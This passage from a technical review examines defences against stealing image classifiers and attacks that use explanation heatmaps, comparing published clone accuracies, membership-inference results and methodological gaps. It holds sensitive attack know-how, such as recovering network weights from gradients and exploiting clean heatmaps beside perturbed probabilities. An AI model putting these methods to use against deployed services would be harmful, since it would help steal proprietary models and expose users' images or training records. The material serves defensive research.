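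| Dataset | Prediction Poisoning | DeepDefense, k = 1 | DeepDefense, k = 3 | DeepDefense, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-17 | 62.13% | 9.19% | 41.91% | 51.84% |
| CUBS-200 | 18.61% | 0.64% | 1.10% | 2.54% |

Random guessing would give 5.9% on Flowers-17 and 0.5% on CUBS-200, so with k = 1 the clones learned almost nothing. But on Flowers-17, preserving the order of the top five classes removes most of the advantage over Prediction Poisoning. A service that shows customers a ranked list would have to accept that loss, at least on a task with few classes. The loss is much smaller on CUBS-200, which has 200 bird species.

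The defence is also slow, because it runs an optimisation for every query. On an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, with a ResNet-18 trained on Flowers-17, it took 1.41 to 1.53 seconds per query, compared with 0.21 to 0.23 for Prediction Poisoning. Covering 50% of the total sensitivity reduced the time to between 0.60 and 0.73 seconds and raised the clone's accuracy by only 1.96 percentage points on average. Even with that reduction, a customer who builds a heatmap from 1,000 masked images would need at least ten minutes of computing on that card.

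### Altering only the probabilities or only the heatmap

Lee and colleagues also tested versions of DeepDefense that altered one output and left the other unchanged. The figures are again clone accuracies.

| Dataset | No defence | Prediction Poisoning | Only heatmaps altered | Only probabilities altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.37% | 64.03% | 82.16% | 26.07% | 17.56% |
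| CIFAR-10 | 81.57% | 68.68% | 75.50% | 55.52% | 47.21% |
| Flowers-17 | 91.91% | 79.41% | 90.44% | 41.91% | 23.90% |

Most of the protection comes from altering the probabilities. Altering only the heatmaps lowered the clone's accuracy by 11 points on MNIST and by less than 2 on Flowers-17. When the probabilities were misleading too, altering the heatmaps lowered accuracy by a further 8 points on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 and by 18 on Flowers-17.

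The version that alters only the probabilities may be the paper's most interesting result for an owner who cares about explanations. It returns the clean heatmap and still beat Prediction Poisoning on all three datasets. In exchange, the owner gives up 8 to 18 points of protection, and the heatmap explains the original prediction rather than the returned probability.

The Flowers-17 figures in this table don't match the earlier ones. With both outputs altered and k = 1, the clone scores 23.90% here but 9.19% in the test of different k values. The figure for Prediction Poisoning is also higher here, at 79.41% instead of 62.13%. Since both figures rose, the researchers probably used a different set-up, perhaps another heatmap method, but the paper doesn't specify which method they used for this table. Oddly, the reported figures are exactly 62.13% and 9.19% in both the timing experiment, which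 used Relevance-CAM, and the test of k, which used Grad-CAM. The ranking of the defences is the same either way, because DeepDefense is more than 50 points ahead of Prediction Poisoning in both sets of figures, but the mismatch makes 9.19% unreliable to quote alone.

### The heatmap scores

Lee and colleagues scored the heatmaps with the fixed-share version of Average Drop (lower is better), keeping the brightest 15% of pixels.

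| Dataset | Grad-CAM, clean | Grad-CAM, defended | Relevance-CAM, clean | Relevance-CAM, defended | Gradient ⊙ Input, clean | Gradient ⊙ Input, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.789 | 0.759 | 0.562 | 0.543 | 0.567 | 0.561 |
| KMNIST | 0.714 | 0.689 | 0.752 | 0.726 | 0.582 | 0.607 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.762 | 0.775 | 0.737 | 0.704 | 0.865 | 0.859 |
| Flowers-17 | 0.513 | 0.515 | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.829 | 0.826 |
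| CUBS-200 | 0.559 | 0.575 | 0.565 | 0.593 | 0.958 | 0.965 |

The differences are small. The largest is 0.032, for Relevance-CAM on CIFAR-10, where the defended maps scored better. Defended maps did better in eight of the fifteen comparisons and worse in seven. A t-test found no significant difference between clean and defended maps (p = 0.758). The paper also shows several pairs of heatmaps for flowers and birds and describes the highlighted regions as almost identical.

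A p-value of 0.758 doesn't show that the maps are equally good, because a test can miss a real difference when the data are too few or too noisy. To show equivalence, the researchers would need to set the largest acceptable change in advance, then show that the plausible range of the change lies within that limit. They don't say which scores went into the test or whether it compared the two maps of each image directly.

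A rough check using the published averages favours the defence. Across the fifteen comparisons, the average change is −0.004, a very slight improvement. If we treat the comparisons as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.014 to 0.007. An owner willing to accept a rise of 0.02 could be fairly satisfied with that. The true uncertainty is larger, because the three heatmap methods share the same five networks.

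Individual comparisons are much less certain because the scores vary widely between images. For Grad-CAM on Flowers-17, the standard deviation is about 0.30, more than a hundred times the difference between the two averages. For Relevance-CAM on MNIST, it is about 0.50, the maximum for scores between 0 and 1. Nearly every digit must have either kept its class score or lost it completely, so the measure could hardly detect a partial change.

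That MNIST figure also gives a clue to the sample size. The standard deviation for the defended maps is 0.5019, slightly above the limit of 0.5 for a full population. The usual sample formula, which divides by one less than the number of images, can exceed 0.5, but with an average of 0.5425 it can reach 0.5019 only if there are fewer than 70 images. If the researchers used that formula, a comparison between two groups of this size couldn't rule out a worsening of about 0.15. Comparing the two maps of each image directly would be more precise.

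The scores for Gradient ⊙ Input on CUBS-200, 0.958 and 0.965, have a different problem. The network loses almost all its confidence whichever map is used to choose the pixels. A random map might lower confidence about as much, but Lee and colleagues don't report one. We can therefore learn very little from those two scores about whether the defence damaged the map.

Average Drop also suits this defence, because the score depends on the ranking of the pixels, which the heatmap penalty is designed to preserve. The result is still useful, because the penalty could have failed, and for most of the maps it evidently didn't fail badly. But, as in the earlier 20-pixel example, damage below the cutoff would not affect the score. The researchers had both maps for every image, so they could also have reported a rank correlation.

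It also matters which network scored the masked images. A masked image is a new query, so DeepDefense would give it its own altered copy of the model. The paper doesn't specify whether the masked scores came from the original model, the copy made for the full image, or a new copy.

Lee and colleagues compared clone accuracy across four defences but scored heatmaps only for their own. Prediction Poisoning does not change the original network, so the network's owner could still supply clean heatmaps. The experiment shows that DeepDefense did little measurable damage to heatmaps on average, but not that it preserves them better than the other defences do.

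### An attacker who keeps only the label

With k = 1, DeepDefense is designed to leave the most probable class unchanged on every query, so an attacker can still use the labels alone, as with other label-preserving defences. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *D-ADD* that such defences give almost no protection against label-only attacks.

Lee and colleagues report no attack that uses only the top label. If DeepDefense always preserves that label, it can't affect such an attack. The clone accuracy of 9.19% therefore applies to an attacker who keeps relying on the altered numbers.

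The same three researchers, Lee, Han and Lee, later trained clones using only the labels a service returned, in *SwiftThief* (2024). Their attack also trains the clone on images it never sends to the service. It uses contrastive learning, which trains the clone to represent two altered versions of the same image in a similar way. With 30,000 queries, the clones' accuracy ranged from 67.70% on CIFAR-10 to 80.87% on MNIST, compared with 94% to 98% for the five protected models.

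On CIFAR-10, DeepDefense held its attacker to 47.21%. The SwiftThief attacker reached 67.70%, but it made three times as many queries, used different images and attacked a different network, so the gap doesn't measure a weakness in DeepDefense. SwiftThief's result does show that labels alone can produce a much better clone than the DeepDefense results suggest. The defence may help more on tasks such as recognising bird species, where Orekondy and colleagues' attacker lost much more accuracy when it used labels instead of probabilities.

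### What a heatmap from a one-query model explains

A heatmap normally explains a fixed network, but DeepDefense uses a different, temporary network for each query image, so each heatmap explains only the network used for that image.

One advantage is that the returned probability and heatmap come from the same copy, so the heatmap explains the probability the customer sees. If the order of the heatmap's values is unchanged, it also shows how the original model ranked the regions. A customer who only wants to know which part of the photograph mattered most then gets the same answer from the copy as from the original.

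Comparisons between images are harder to interpret. Suppose the background has a heatmap value of 0.5 in one person's photograph and 0.4 in another's. The original model may have relied on the background more in the first photograph, or the two copies may have distorted the value differently. The ranking of regions within each photograph would still be usable, but differences in heatmap brightness between photographs might not be. This matters for fairness checks, which often involve comparing many people.

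Customers also can't easily test the map. If they hide the brightest region and send the image again, a new copy of the model answers. Suppose hiding the cat's head lowers the true cat probability from 0.67 to 0.45. The service could return 0.50 for the whole photograph and 0.55 for the masked one, as long as "cat" stays first in both. The head would then appear to count slightly against "cat", although it actually adds 0.22 to the probability.

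When a heatmap is built from queries, this problem arises with every mask. The loss does not link the outputs for two similar images, but each copy of the model starts from the same weights, so some of the distortion might cancel out. Lee and colleagues scored only heatmaps that the owner computes, so there is no evidence on how well LIME, RISE or occlusion would work on a service with this defence.

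### Later work on DeepDefense

As of late 2026, DeepDefense appears to have no published replication, no improved version and no attack designed specifically to defeat it. *SwiftThief* describes it as a different approach from earlier perturbations but tests its new attack only against Prediction Poisoning. Its conclusion mentions attacks that exploit heatmaps as future work. ML Anthology's *Han, Sungmin* page lists the second author's papers up to 2025. They include *SwiftThief* and two papers on explanation methods, but no follow-up to DeepDefense.

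Other researchers have largely overlooked DeepDefense. Mei and colleagues tabulate the limitations of ten defences, but DeepDefense isn't one of them. In *SoK*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) survey 25 attacks that exploit explanations and list 12 relevant defences, also omitting DeepDefense. Yet their conclusions support its basic design. They warn that protecting one output doesn't protect another that the service releases with it, and they advise owners to test the combination. They also ask designers of explanation defences to report both the attacker's success and a suitable measure of explanation quality, as Lee and colleagues had done four years earlier.

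## Extraction experiments in which the attacker also receives heatmaps

An owner who perturbs the probabilities could still return the clean heatmap with them. One version of DeepDefense did this and lost 8 to 18 points of protection. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a clean heatmap helps an attacker. Several groups have measured this, but nearly always with unaltered probabilities.

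In their 2026 survey, Oksuz and colleagues define the quantity to measure, which they call marginal leakage:

marginal leakage = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

M is a measure of success, such as the clone's accuracy, and A is the attack. The attacker receives predictions o and explanations e, has background knowledge K and makes Q queries. Only e may differ between the two terms. M can also be the number of queries needed to reach a given accuracy. Many papers also change the training method, the choice of queries or the clone's architecture, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from the explanation. The DeepDefense figures don't measure marginal leakage either, because Lee and colleagues compared attacks that used clean heatmaps with attacks that used altered ones, but not with attacks that used none.

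### What one gradient reveals

A class score is a single number, while its gradient has one number for every pixel. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) calculated how many queries this saves an attacker in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*. In a linear model, f(x) = w · x, the gradient is w, so one gradient query reveals the whole model. An attacker who sees only scores needs one query per pixel, or 784 for MNIST images.

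Adding a sigmoid to turn the score into a probability p changes little. The gradient is then p(1 − p)w, and the attacker divides by p(1 − p) to get w. If p is 0.90 and the gradient for two features is (0.18, −0.09), dividing by 0.09 gives the correct weights, 2 and −1. If the owner perturbs the probability to 0.80 but returns the clean gradient, the attacker divides by 0.16 and gets about 1.13 and −0.56. These weights are too small, so the clone will be less confident than it should be. But their ratio is right, and the clone gives every input the same label as the original, so for this model the perturbation protects only the confidence values.

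Milli and colleagues' main theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer:

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ max(Aᵢ · x, 0)

Each of the h hidden units computes a weighted sum of the pixels, Aᵢ · x, and applies a ReLU, which outputs zero if the sum is negative. The gradient is constant within each region of image space where the same units are active. When an image crosses into the next region, one unit switches on or off and the gradient changes by exactly that unit's contribution, wᵢAᵢ. For example, if the gradient is (3, 1) on one side and (2, 0) on the other, the unit that switched contributes (1, 1). The change leaves the sign ambiguous, but a few function values are enough to determine it.

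With high probability, on the order of h log h queries are enough to recover a network with h hidden units that computes the same function, regardless of the number of pixels d. A counting argument shows that this is close to the minimum. The network has dh + h parameters, and each query returns d + 1 numbers (the gradient and the score), so at least h queries are necessary. For a network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units, the minimum is 100 queries with gradients and 78,500 with scores alone.

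The theorem assumes that the units' weight vectors are linearly independent, so there can't be more hidden units than pixels. It also assumes that the attacker can query any input and receive exact gradients. Commercial image classifiers have many more layers, and Milli and colleagues left even the three-layer case open.

### Ten queries instead of a thousand

For deeper networks, Milli and colleagues trained clones to match the protected model's predictions, with or without a second loss for matching its gradients. The attacker had 10,000 images from the same dataset as the training images, and the clones had the same architecture as the protected model.

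| Dataset | Protected model | Reduction in queries from gradients |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One layer | about 1,000 times (one query was enough) |
| MNIST | Two layers | about 100 times |
| MNIST | Small convolutional network | about 100 times |
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional network | at least 100 times |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG11 and ResNet-18 | about 10 times |

On MNIST, the convolutional clone reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 queries with predictions alone. Because the images, the architecture and most of the training were the same, this comparison comes close to measuring how much more gradients leak than predictions alone.

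Gradients reduced the number of queries least for VGG11 and ResNet-18, the networks most like those that companies sell. The reduction also depended on the clone's architecture. It was still about tenfold when a VGG11 clone copied a ResNet-18, but very small when a ResNet-18 clone copied a VGG11. Gradients helped more when the attacker had no suitable images. With random noise as queries, the MNIST clone reached 84% after 10 gradient queries, but only 71% after 10,000 prediction queries.

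An attacker who makes fewer queries may still receive about as much information. If each MNIST gradient covers a single class, 10 gradient queries return 7,840 gradient values and 100 probabilities. The 1,000 prediction queries return a similar amount of data, 10,000 probabilities. The attacker gains because services charge and set limits by the query. Oksuz and colleagues point out that "one query" can involve very different amounts of computation, since a single LIME or SHAP explanation may require the service to run the model many times.

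### Attackers who have no images

In MEGEX, an attack first described in 2021, the attacker has no photographs and trains a generator to produce images on which the clone and the protected model disagree. Improving the generator requires knowing how the disagreement would change if each pixel changed, which depends on the protected model's gradient. MEGEX takes this gradient directly from the returned explanation, while earlier attacks such as DFME estimate it from large numbers of predictions.

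Oksuz and colleagues report that DFME needed 20 million queries to produce a CIFAR-10 clone with 81.13% accuracy. MEGEX reached the same accuracy with 2.5 million queries and 91.61% with 20 million. At the 2016 price of 50 cents per thousand queries, the 81.13% clone would cost $1,250 with MEGEX instead of $10,000 with DFME. The MEGEX paper includes its own run of DFME, with closely matched architectures and training choices, so the gradients probably account for most of the eightfold saving.

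MEGEX assumes that each answer includes a raw gradient for every class, which contains much more information than a normal heatmap. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is 3,072 values for each of ten classes, or 30,720 numbers. A customer who asks why the model answered "cat" normally gets a map for one class, processed to make it readable.

Miura, Shibahara and Yanai (2022), in a follow-up paper also called *MEGEX*, tested whether the attack still works after such processing. They used SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. The latter, which Google's explanation service offers, averages the gradient along a path from a black image to the real one and multiplies the result by the pixel values.

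On CIFAR-10, only the raw gradients worked well. With SmoothGrad, the clone reached about 60% accuracy when the map averaged 25 noisy copies and about 40% with 1 or 10 copies. Integrated Gradients also gave about 40%. DFME reached 81% without any heatmap, so an attacker would ignore a SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients heatmap. The same researchers had found in an earlier test that SmoothGrad hindered the attack. On Fashion-MNIST, which is easier, SmoothGrad worked about as well as raw gradients, and only Integrated Gradients failed.

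Every version of the attack succeeded on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, including a baseline whose generator learned nothing and produced only random images. Without that baseline, the SVHN results would have looked like another success for explanation-guided extraction.

Miura and colleagues suggest that making a heatmap easier for people to interpret may remove information that an attacker needs. Their SmoothGrad results only partly fit this, because averaging more copies makes a map more readable but also made the attack stronger. Milli and colleagues found practically no difference between SmoothGrad and raw gradients. The results probably disagree because the two attacks use the gradient differently. Milli and colleagues train a clone to imitate the gradient, and a slightly blurred gradient is still a reasonable target, whereas MEGEX needs the gradient at one exact image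 to decide how to change that image.

### Heatmaps as a second training target

In the DeepDefense experiments, the attacker trained on both predictions and heatmaps. Zhao and colleagues treat this as the general form of explanation-guided extraction and conclude that explanations significantly improve extraction in a range of settings.

In *Towards explainable model extraction attacks*, Yan, Hou and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers in which one network learned to produce both the prediction and the heatmap. Oksuz and colleagues, who consider this one of the cleaner comparisons, report that adding the heatmaps raised the clone's accuracy.

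| Dataset | Largest gain from heatmaps, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.25 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.45 |

These are the best results across four heatmap methods, so a typical gain would be smaller.

This pattern is compatible with Milli and colleagues' finding that the benefit was greatest for simple models, because the two studies measured benefit differently. Milli and colleagues counted the queries needed to reach a given accuracy, whereas Yan and colleagues compared accuracies. An attacker with enough queries can copy an MNIST classifier almost perfectly from predictions alone, so a heatmap can add little accuracy, even if it would have saved many queries early on. On CIFAR-10 there is more room for improvement. To avoid confusing the two measures, Oksuz and colleagues recommend plotting the clone's agreement with the protected model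 against the number of queries.

*Explanation-based data-free model extraction attacks* describes an attack that generates its own images and uses Grad-CAM or LIME maps. It beat two prediction-only attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but this is weaker evidence about the effect of heatmaps because the attacks may differ in other ways. Explanations also helped EGSteal, an attack on networks that classify graphs. On a chemical compound dataset, its fidelity was 11.59 percentage points higher than that of a prediction-only version, though Oksuz and colleagues note that the gain varied with the architecture and the explanation method.

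### Where the attacker gets the explanation

A study can isolate the effect of an explanation and still give a model's owner little guidance on what to release, because the attacker may have another way to get the explanation. Oksuz and colleagues distinguish five ways to get one.

| Path | How the attacker gets the explanation |
|---|---|
| Target-released | The service returns it with the attacker's own query |
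| Attacker-derived | The attacker computes it from returned predictions or from a clone |
| Secondary disclosure | Someone shares, leaks or steals an explanation made for another user |
| Privileged access | The attacker uses information from training or debugging |
| Released global artifact | The owner publishes a simpler model that explains the whole classifier |

Milli and colleagues, MEGEX and the 2022 experiments by Yan and colleagues all assume that the service returns the explanation. In 2023, Yan's group also tested their XaMEA attack with heatmaps that the attacker had derived, and these gave part of the advantage that returned heatmaps give. An attacker who builds a heatmap from returned scores has no information about the protected model beyond those scores. So some of the benefit in these experiments must come from using the predictions better, and withholding the official heatmap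 wouldn't remove it.

A clean heatmap could be more useful to an attacker when the model's probabilities are perturbed than the experiments with true probabilities suggest. A careful attacker can work out much of a heatmap from accurate scores, which makes the owner's version partly redundant. If perturbation makes the scores misleading, a map built from them is misleading too, and the owner's clean heatmap contains information that the attacker can't get elsewhere.

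### Rankings and bin edges in tabular data

Some attackers use explanations to choose their next queries instead of training the clone to imitate the explanations. *AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2024) does this with LIME and SHAP on simple classifiers, mostly for tabular data. The explanation identifies the features that matter most near a data point, and the attacker changes those features to see whether the label changes. With 100 queries, the attack produced a clone very similar to a logistic regression model of breast cancer data.

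The attack failed on images when LIME and SHAP scored individual pixels. One pixel seldom has much effect on a prediction, so a ranking of pixels is a poor guide to what to change next. This single study tested one way of using the maps, and its result doesn't contradict the gains Yan and colleagues got from training on whole heatmaps.

In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated which part of the explanation had made *AUTOLYCUS* effective. LIME's explanations of tabular data contain a ranking of the features and a set of bin edges. The bin edges are there because LIME divides each continuous feature into ranges. It might report, for instance, that an income between 20,000 and 35,000 counted against an applicant. The researchers tested each part separately on all 30 combinations of six datasets and five types of classifier.

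Choosing features at random worked as well overall as following the ranking, with an average difference of −0.16 percentage points for SHAP (95% interval −1.77 to 1.35) and −0.64 for LIME (−2.53 to 1.18). Bin edges raised the clone's fidelity by 6.66 points on average and by up to 41.

By default, however, LIME places its bin edges at the quartiles of a background dataset, so they depend on the data rather than the model. Magara and colleagues had the attacker compute quartiles from its own data, and the attack worked just as well. The largest effect was on a dataset with 17 kinds of crop.

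| Information used to choose queries | Fidelity, logistic regression on crop data | Average fidelity, all 30 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 38.9% | 68.8% |
| Service's ranking | 39.5% | 69.6% |
| Service's ranking and bin edges | 80.4% | 76.3% |
| Attacker's own bin edges, no explanation | 82.3% | 76.8% |
| Attacker's own bin edges and a better search, no explanation | 91.6% | 80.1% |

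The fourth row shows that the explanation leaked almost nothing about the model that the attacker couldn't calculate on their own, although comparing only the first and third rows would suggest that it leaked a great deal. Even one example per class was enough to compute useful bin edges for the crop data. The service's edges had a clear advantage, 5.4 points on average, only when the attacker had no examples of most of the classes.

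The last row shows the results of the CUTPURSE attack. On datasets with continuous features, it beat *AUTOLYCUS* by 7.0 points without requesting any explanations, but it was 2.5 points worse on datasets with categorical features.

Magara and colleagues limit their conclusions to LIME and SHAP with default settings and to simple tabular classifiers. An attacker can calculate quartiles from background data but not gradients, which come from the model's weights. The experimental design would still transfer well to images. An experimenter could replace the service's heatmap with one from the attacker's current clone, or with a simple map of the edges in the photograph, and see how much of the 9.25-point gain on CIFAR-10 remains. XaMEA's use of attacker-derived maps comes closest to such a test.

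### A clean heatmap beside altered probabilities

If the heatmap is a raw gradient, releasing a clean one largely defeats the perturbation, because adding up the gradient along a path between two images gives the exact difference between their true scores. In the earlier example, hiding the cat's head lowered the returned probability by only 0.08, but clean gradients along the path between the two images would add up to the true difference, 0.22. An attacker who repeated this for other images would recover the true cat probability everywhere, apart from one unknown constant.

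Most heatmaps reveal less than that. They are usually rescaled, which removes the size of the gradient and so prevents this sum. A Grad-CAM map with 14 by 14 cells also has only 196 values, and enlarging it adds no information, while the raw gradient of a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528. A rescaled Grad-CAM map for the top class should therefore be much safer to release than a gradient, though none of these experiments measured the difference when the scores were also perturbed.

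An attacker who suspects the probabilities are false can also ignore them and train on the top label and the clean heatmap. *Can Subgraph Explanations Be Weaponized to Steal Graph Neural Networks?* describes a similar attack on graph classifiers that needs only the predicted class and a yes-or-no mask of the important parts of the graph.

The DeepDefense ablation is still the best available evidence for images. On two of its three datasets, most clearly Flowers-17, replacing altered heatmaps with clean ones helped the attacker more when the accompanying probabilities were altered than when they were true. No one appears to have repeated the comparison with Prediction Poisoning, Reverse Sigmoid or GRAD², the defences under which a model's owner could most easily supply a clean heatmap.

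## Experiments that perturb the heatmap itself

A model's owner can compute a heatmap and alter it before releasing it. Researchers have tried this to make a model harder to copy, to hide the image a user submitted, and to hide which records were in the training data. An alteration that prevents one of these attacks may not prevent the others, because the attackers use the map differently. Someone training a clone needs maps that are right on average over thousands of images, whereas someone reconstructing a user's face has only one map and needs its detail.

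### Noise against model extraction

There is little direct evidence on whether perturbing heatmaps hinders copying. When DeepDefense altered only the heatmaps, the clone lost 11 points of accuracy on MNIST and less than 2 on Flowers-17. The other test used the image-generating attack from *Explanation-based data-free model extraction attacks* and perturbed the returned maps in the style of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a simple way to construct adversarial examples. FGSM moves every value by the same small amount, each in the direction that raises a loss. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the perturbation changed the clone's accuracy by only 0.49 percentage points on SVHN and 0.65 on CIFAR-10.

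Oksuz and colleagues suggest that a perturbation can visibly change a heatmap and still leave enough structure for extraction. Alternatively, the heatmaps may have contributed little to the attack, in which case perturbing them could not have weakened it much. Running the same attack without heatmaps would show which explanation is right. If the clone lost, say, 9 points, the heatmaps had been useful and the perturbation failed to prevent that, whereas a loss of half a point would mean they had added almost nothing.

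Random noise has a further weakness. Suppose the clone's heatmap H_A is trained to match the returned map by squared error, and the owner adds independent noise n with an average of zero to the clean map H. The expected loss for each cell is

E[(H + n − H_A)²] = (H − H_A)² + E[n²]

The last term doesn't depend on the clone, so the best value for H_A is still the clean one. Noise makes training slower and less stable, but its effects largely cancel out over enough images. To cause a lasting error in the clone's maps, the owner has to shift the maps it trains on in a consistent direction.

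Altering counterfactuals, a different kind of explanation, has worked better. A counterfactual is a nearby input that would get a different label, such as the same loan application with a higher income. Oksuz and colleagues describe an experiment by Ezzeddine and colleagues, who generated counterfactuals under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect an output. The clones' agreement with the protected model fell towards the level that attackers reached without counterfactuals. This result may not apply to heatmaps, because counterfactuals help attackers by showing where the label changes, which heatmaps don't do directly.

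### A noise generator that hides the user's image

An attacker who intercepts a service's answer to a photograph, but not the photograph itself, can try to reconstruct the photograph. The attacker sends other images to the same service, collects the probabilities and heatmaps, and trains an inversion network to turn such answers back into pictures. In *Learning to Generate Inversion-Resistant Model Explanations*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2022) designed a defence called GNIME, which protects the user's input and leaves the model and its probabilities unchanged.

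GNIME trains two networks against each other. A noise generator receives the clean map H and the probabilities y, and produces an altered map H̃. An inversion network R tries to recover the image x. The two networks take turns. The inversion network minimises

‖x − R(H, y)‖² + ‖x − R(H̃, y)‖²

and the generator minimises

‖H − H̃‖² − λ ‖x − R(H̃, y)‖²

where each squared distance is an average over pixels. The generator's first term keeps the altered map close to the clean one. The second has a minus sign, so it rewards bad reconstructions, and λ sets its weight (500 for faces, 100 for the other datasets). The inversion network also practises on clean maps, which stops it from overfitting to the altered ones. After training, the owner discards the inversion network and passes every heatmap through the generator before release.

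In the main test, the attackers adapted by training new inversion networks on the altered maps, using images from the same distribution as the model's training data. The researchers then checked how often a separate classifier matched each reconstructed face to the correct person out of 1,000. One of the heatmap methods was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels.

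| Heatmap method | Clean heatmap | Random noise | Optimised noise | GNIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 10.00% | 6.90% | 5.70% | 2.54% |
| Grad-CAM | 10.97% | 8.60% | 7.95% | 4.45% |
| LRP | 21.47% | 15.59% | 12.07% | 3.26% |

An attacker with only the probabilities scored 2.17%, so GNIME removed most of what the heatmaps had added. The other two kinds of noise had the same average size but removed much less. The optimised noise targeted one inversion network and didn't work well against the networks that attackers trained separately. The FGSM test on clones may have had the same problem.

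The researchers also tried attackers who trained on faces from a different collection. With LRP, GNIME cut their success from 20.86% to 0.12%. That drop overstates the protection, because these attackers could ignore the altered map and score 1.71% from the probabilities alone.

To measure usefulness, Jeong and colleagues multiplied each image by its clean map and by its altered map, then compared the network's internal features for the two products. The resulting similarity score, DeePSiM, ranged from 0.67 for LRP on faces to 0.96 for gradients on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, reconstructions from probabilities alone barely resembled the originals (their SSIM was 0.17) but scored 0.83 on almost the same measure, so the 0.88 for altered LRP maps is weak evidence that the maps survived. The 0.67 on faces is stronger evidence, because such reconstructions scored only 0.19 there. DeePSiM does not show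 whether the brightest regions kept their order in either case.

Jeong and colleagues also considered a service that releases no heatmaps, so the attacker trains a clone of the model and computes heatmaps from the clone. When the service applied Reverse Sigmoid to its probabilities, the reconstructed faces had an SSIM of 0.493, about the same as the 0.496 for GNIME with LRP. A defence against copying may therefore also protect users' images by degrading the clone that the attacker needs.

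### MemGuard and the unprotected heatmap

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This can be damaging in itself, for example if every record came from a patient with the same disease.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Please Tell Me More*, showed how heatmaps can help an attacker work out whether an image was in the training set. The attacker masks the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest, a few at a time, and records how the model's confidence falls. This is essentially the deletion curve used to test heatmaps. Confidence tends to fall further for images from the training set. The attacker also masks pixels in the opposite order, and learns which patterns suggest that an image was in the training set from a shadow model, a stand-in whose training records the attacker knows.

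MemGuard, an existing defence, alters the confidence scores to confuse an attacker's membership classifier but leaves the heatmap unchanged. Such attacks are usually measured by AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random training record above a random outside one, so guessing scores 0.5. Oksuz and colleagues report that, with MemGuard on, the attack still had an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885 using LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad. In a representative CIFAR-100 test without a defence, the AUC was 0.915 to 0.931 across seven heatmap methods, so MemGuard probably lowered it by only a few hundredths.

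Sharma, Fok and Thing (2026), in *TIER*, got a similar result. They measured the attack's balanced accuracy, which averages the attacker's success rates on training records and on outside records, so guessing again gives 0.5. On CIFAR-100, balanced accuracy was 0.79 to 0.87 without a defence and 0.79 to 0.86 with MemGuard.

Protecting one output therefore leaves the other exposed. For example, an owner who alters the heatmap but returns true probabilities is still open to attacks that need only probabilities.

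In this case, though, the confidence scores that MemGuard was supposed to protect also leaked information. The attacker used the heatmap to choose which pixels to mask, but got the evidence from the scores. Oksuz and colleagues point out that a version of the attack without heatmaps still did much better than older attacks. MemGuard seems to disguise single answers but leave the trend across many masked copies fairly intact. If so, an honest customer might also be able to build a usable heatmap by masking, although these experiments didn't measure the quality of such maps.

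### Clipping, masking and noise in DeepLeak

Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLeak*, also wanted to protect training records, but their attacker sees only heatmaps. A shadow model produces heatmaps for records inside and outside its training set, and a classifier learns to tell the two groups apart. They measured leakage as the share of training records the attack identifies when it wrongly flags one in a thousand outside records.

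They tested 15 explanation methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. For methods with adjustable settings, such as LIME's number of image segments, DeepLeak searches for settings that leak less. For five methods without such settings, it alters the finished map in three steps:

1. Clip extreme values to a fixed range.
2. Set values below a threshold to zero.
3. Add Gaussian noise.

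A heatmap might have the values 0.9, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.02. Clipping at 0.5 changes these to 0.5, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.02, and a threshold of 0.1 then leaves 0.5, 0.3, 0 and 0. The top two values keep their order, but the first is no longer three times the second. Adding noise might then give 0.42, 0.38, 0.06 and −0.04.

Among other results for CIFAR-100, Ben Hmida and colleagues report that their changes cut leakage by 46.5% to 95%, with an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3%.

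| Method | Treatment | Leakage before | Leakage after | Change in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient (absolute value) | Clip, mask, noise | 18.84% | 0.00% | −98.7% |
| Gradient ⊙ Input | Clip, mask, noise | 24.68% | 0.00% | −64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | New settings | 6.78% | 0.26% | −24.8% |
| SHAP | New settings | 11.80% | 0.06% | −4.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | New settings | 16.42% | 4.02% | +0.04% |

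The results in the "before" column depend heavily on how the researchers built the attack. They trained the shadow model's attack classifier on outside records from a different distribution, so it may partly have learned to distinguish kinds of image. When the training and outside records came from the same distribution, the attack identified only 0.07% to 0.52% of CIFAR-10 training records.

The 3.3% figure is even less reliable as a measure of explanation quality. Any fall in sensitivity to small changes in the image counts as a gain in usefulness, so a blank map would get the best possible score. Ben Hmida and colleagues also tried the infidelity metric but dropped it because its values ranged from tens for some methods to tens of thousands for others.

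In a test of the separate steps on GTSRB, masking alone raised the input gradient's sensitivity by 114%, noise alone lowered it by 88%, and all three steps together lowered it by 89%. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from the noise. The researchers explain that the added noise swamps the effect of small changes to the image. That may be true, but it doesn't make the map more informative. A rank correlation between the clean and altered maps would have measured the customer's loss much more directly.

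### TIER retrains the model

TIER, the defence that Sharma and colleagues designed against the masking attack, also protects training records. It changes the model during training, and the released heatmap changes as a consequence. At each step, the software ranks the pixels by gradient, masks the top 5%, 10% and 20%, and compares the new predictions with the originals. The training loss is

L = L_ce + λ(L_KL + β L_var)

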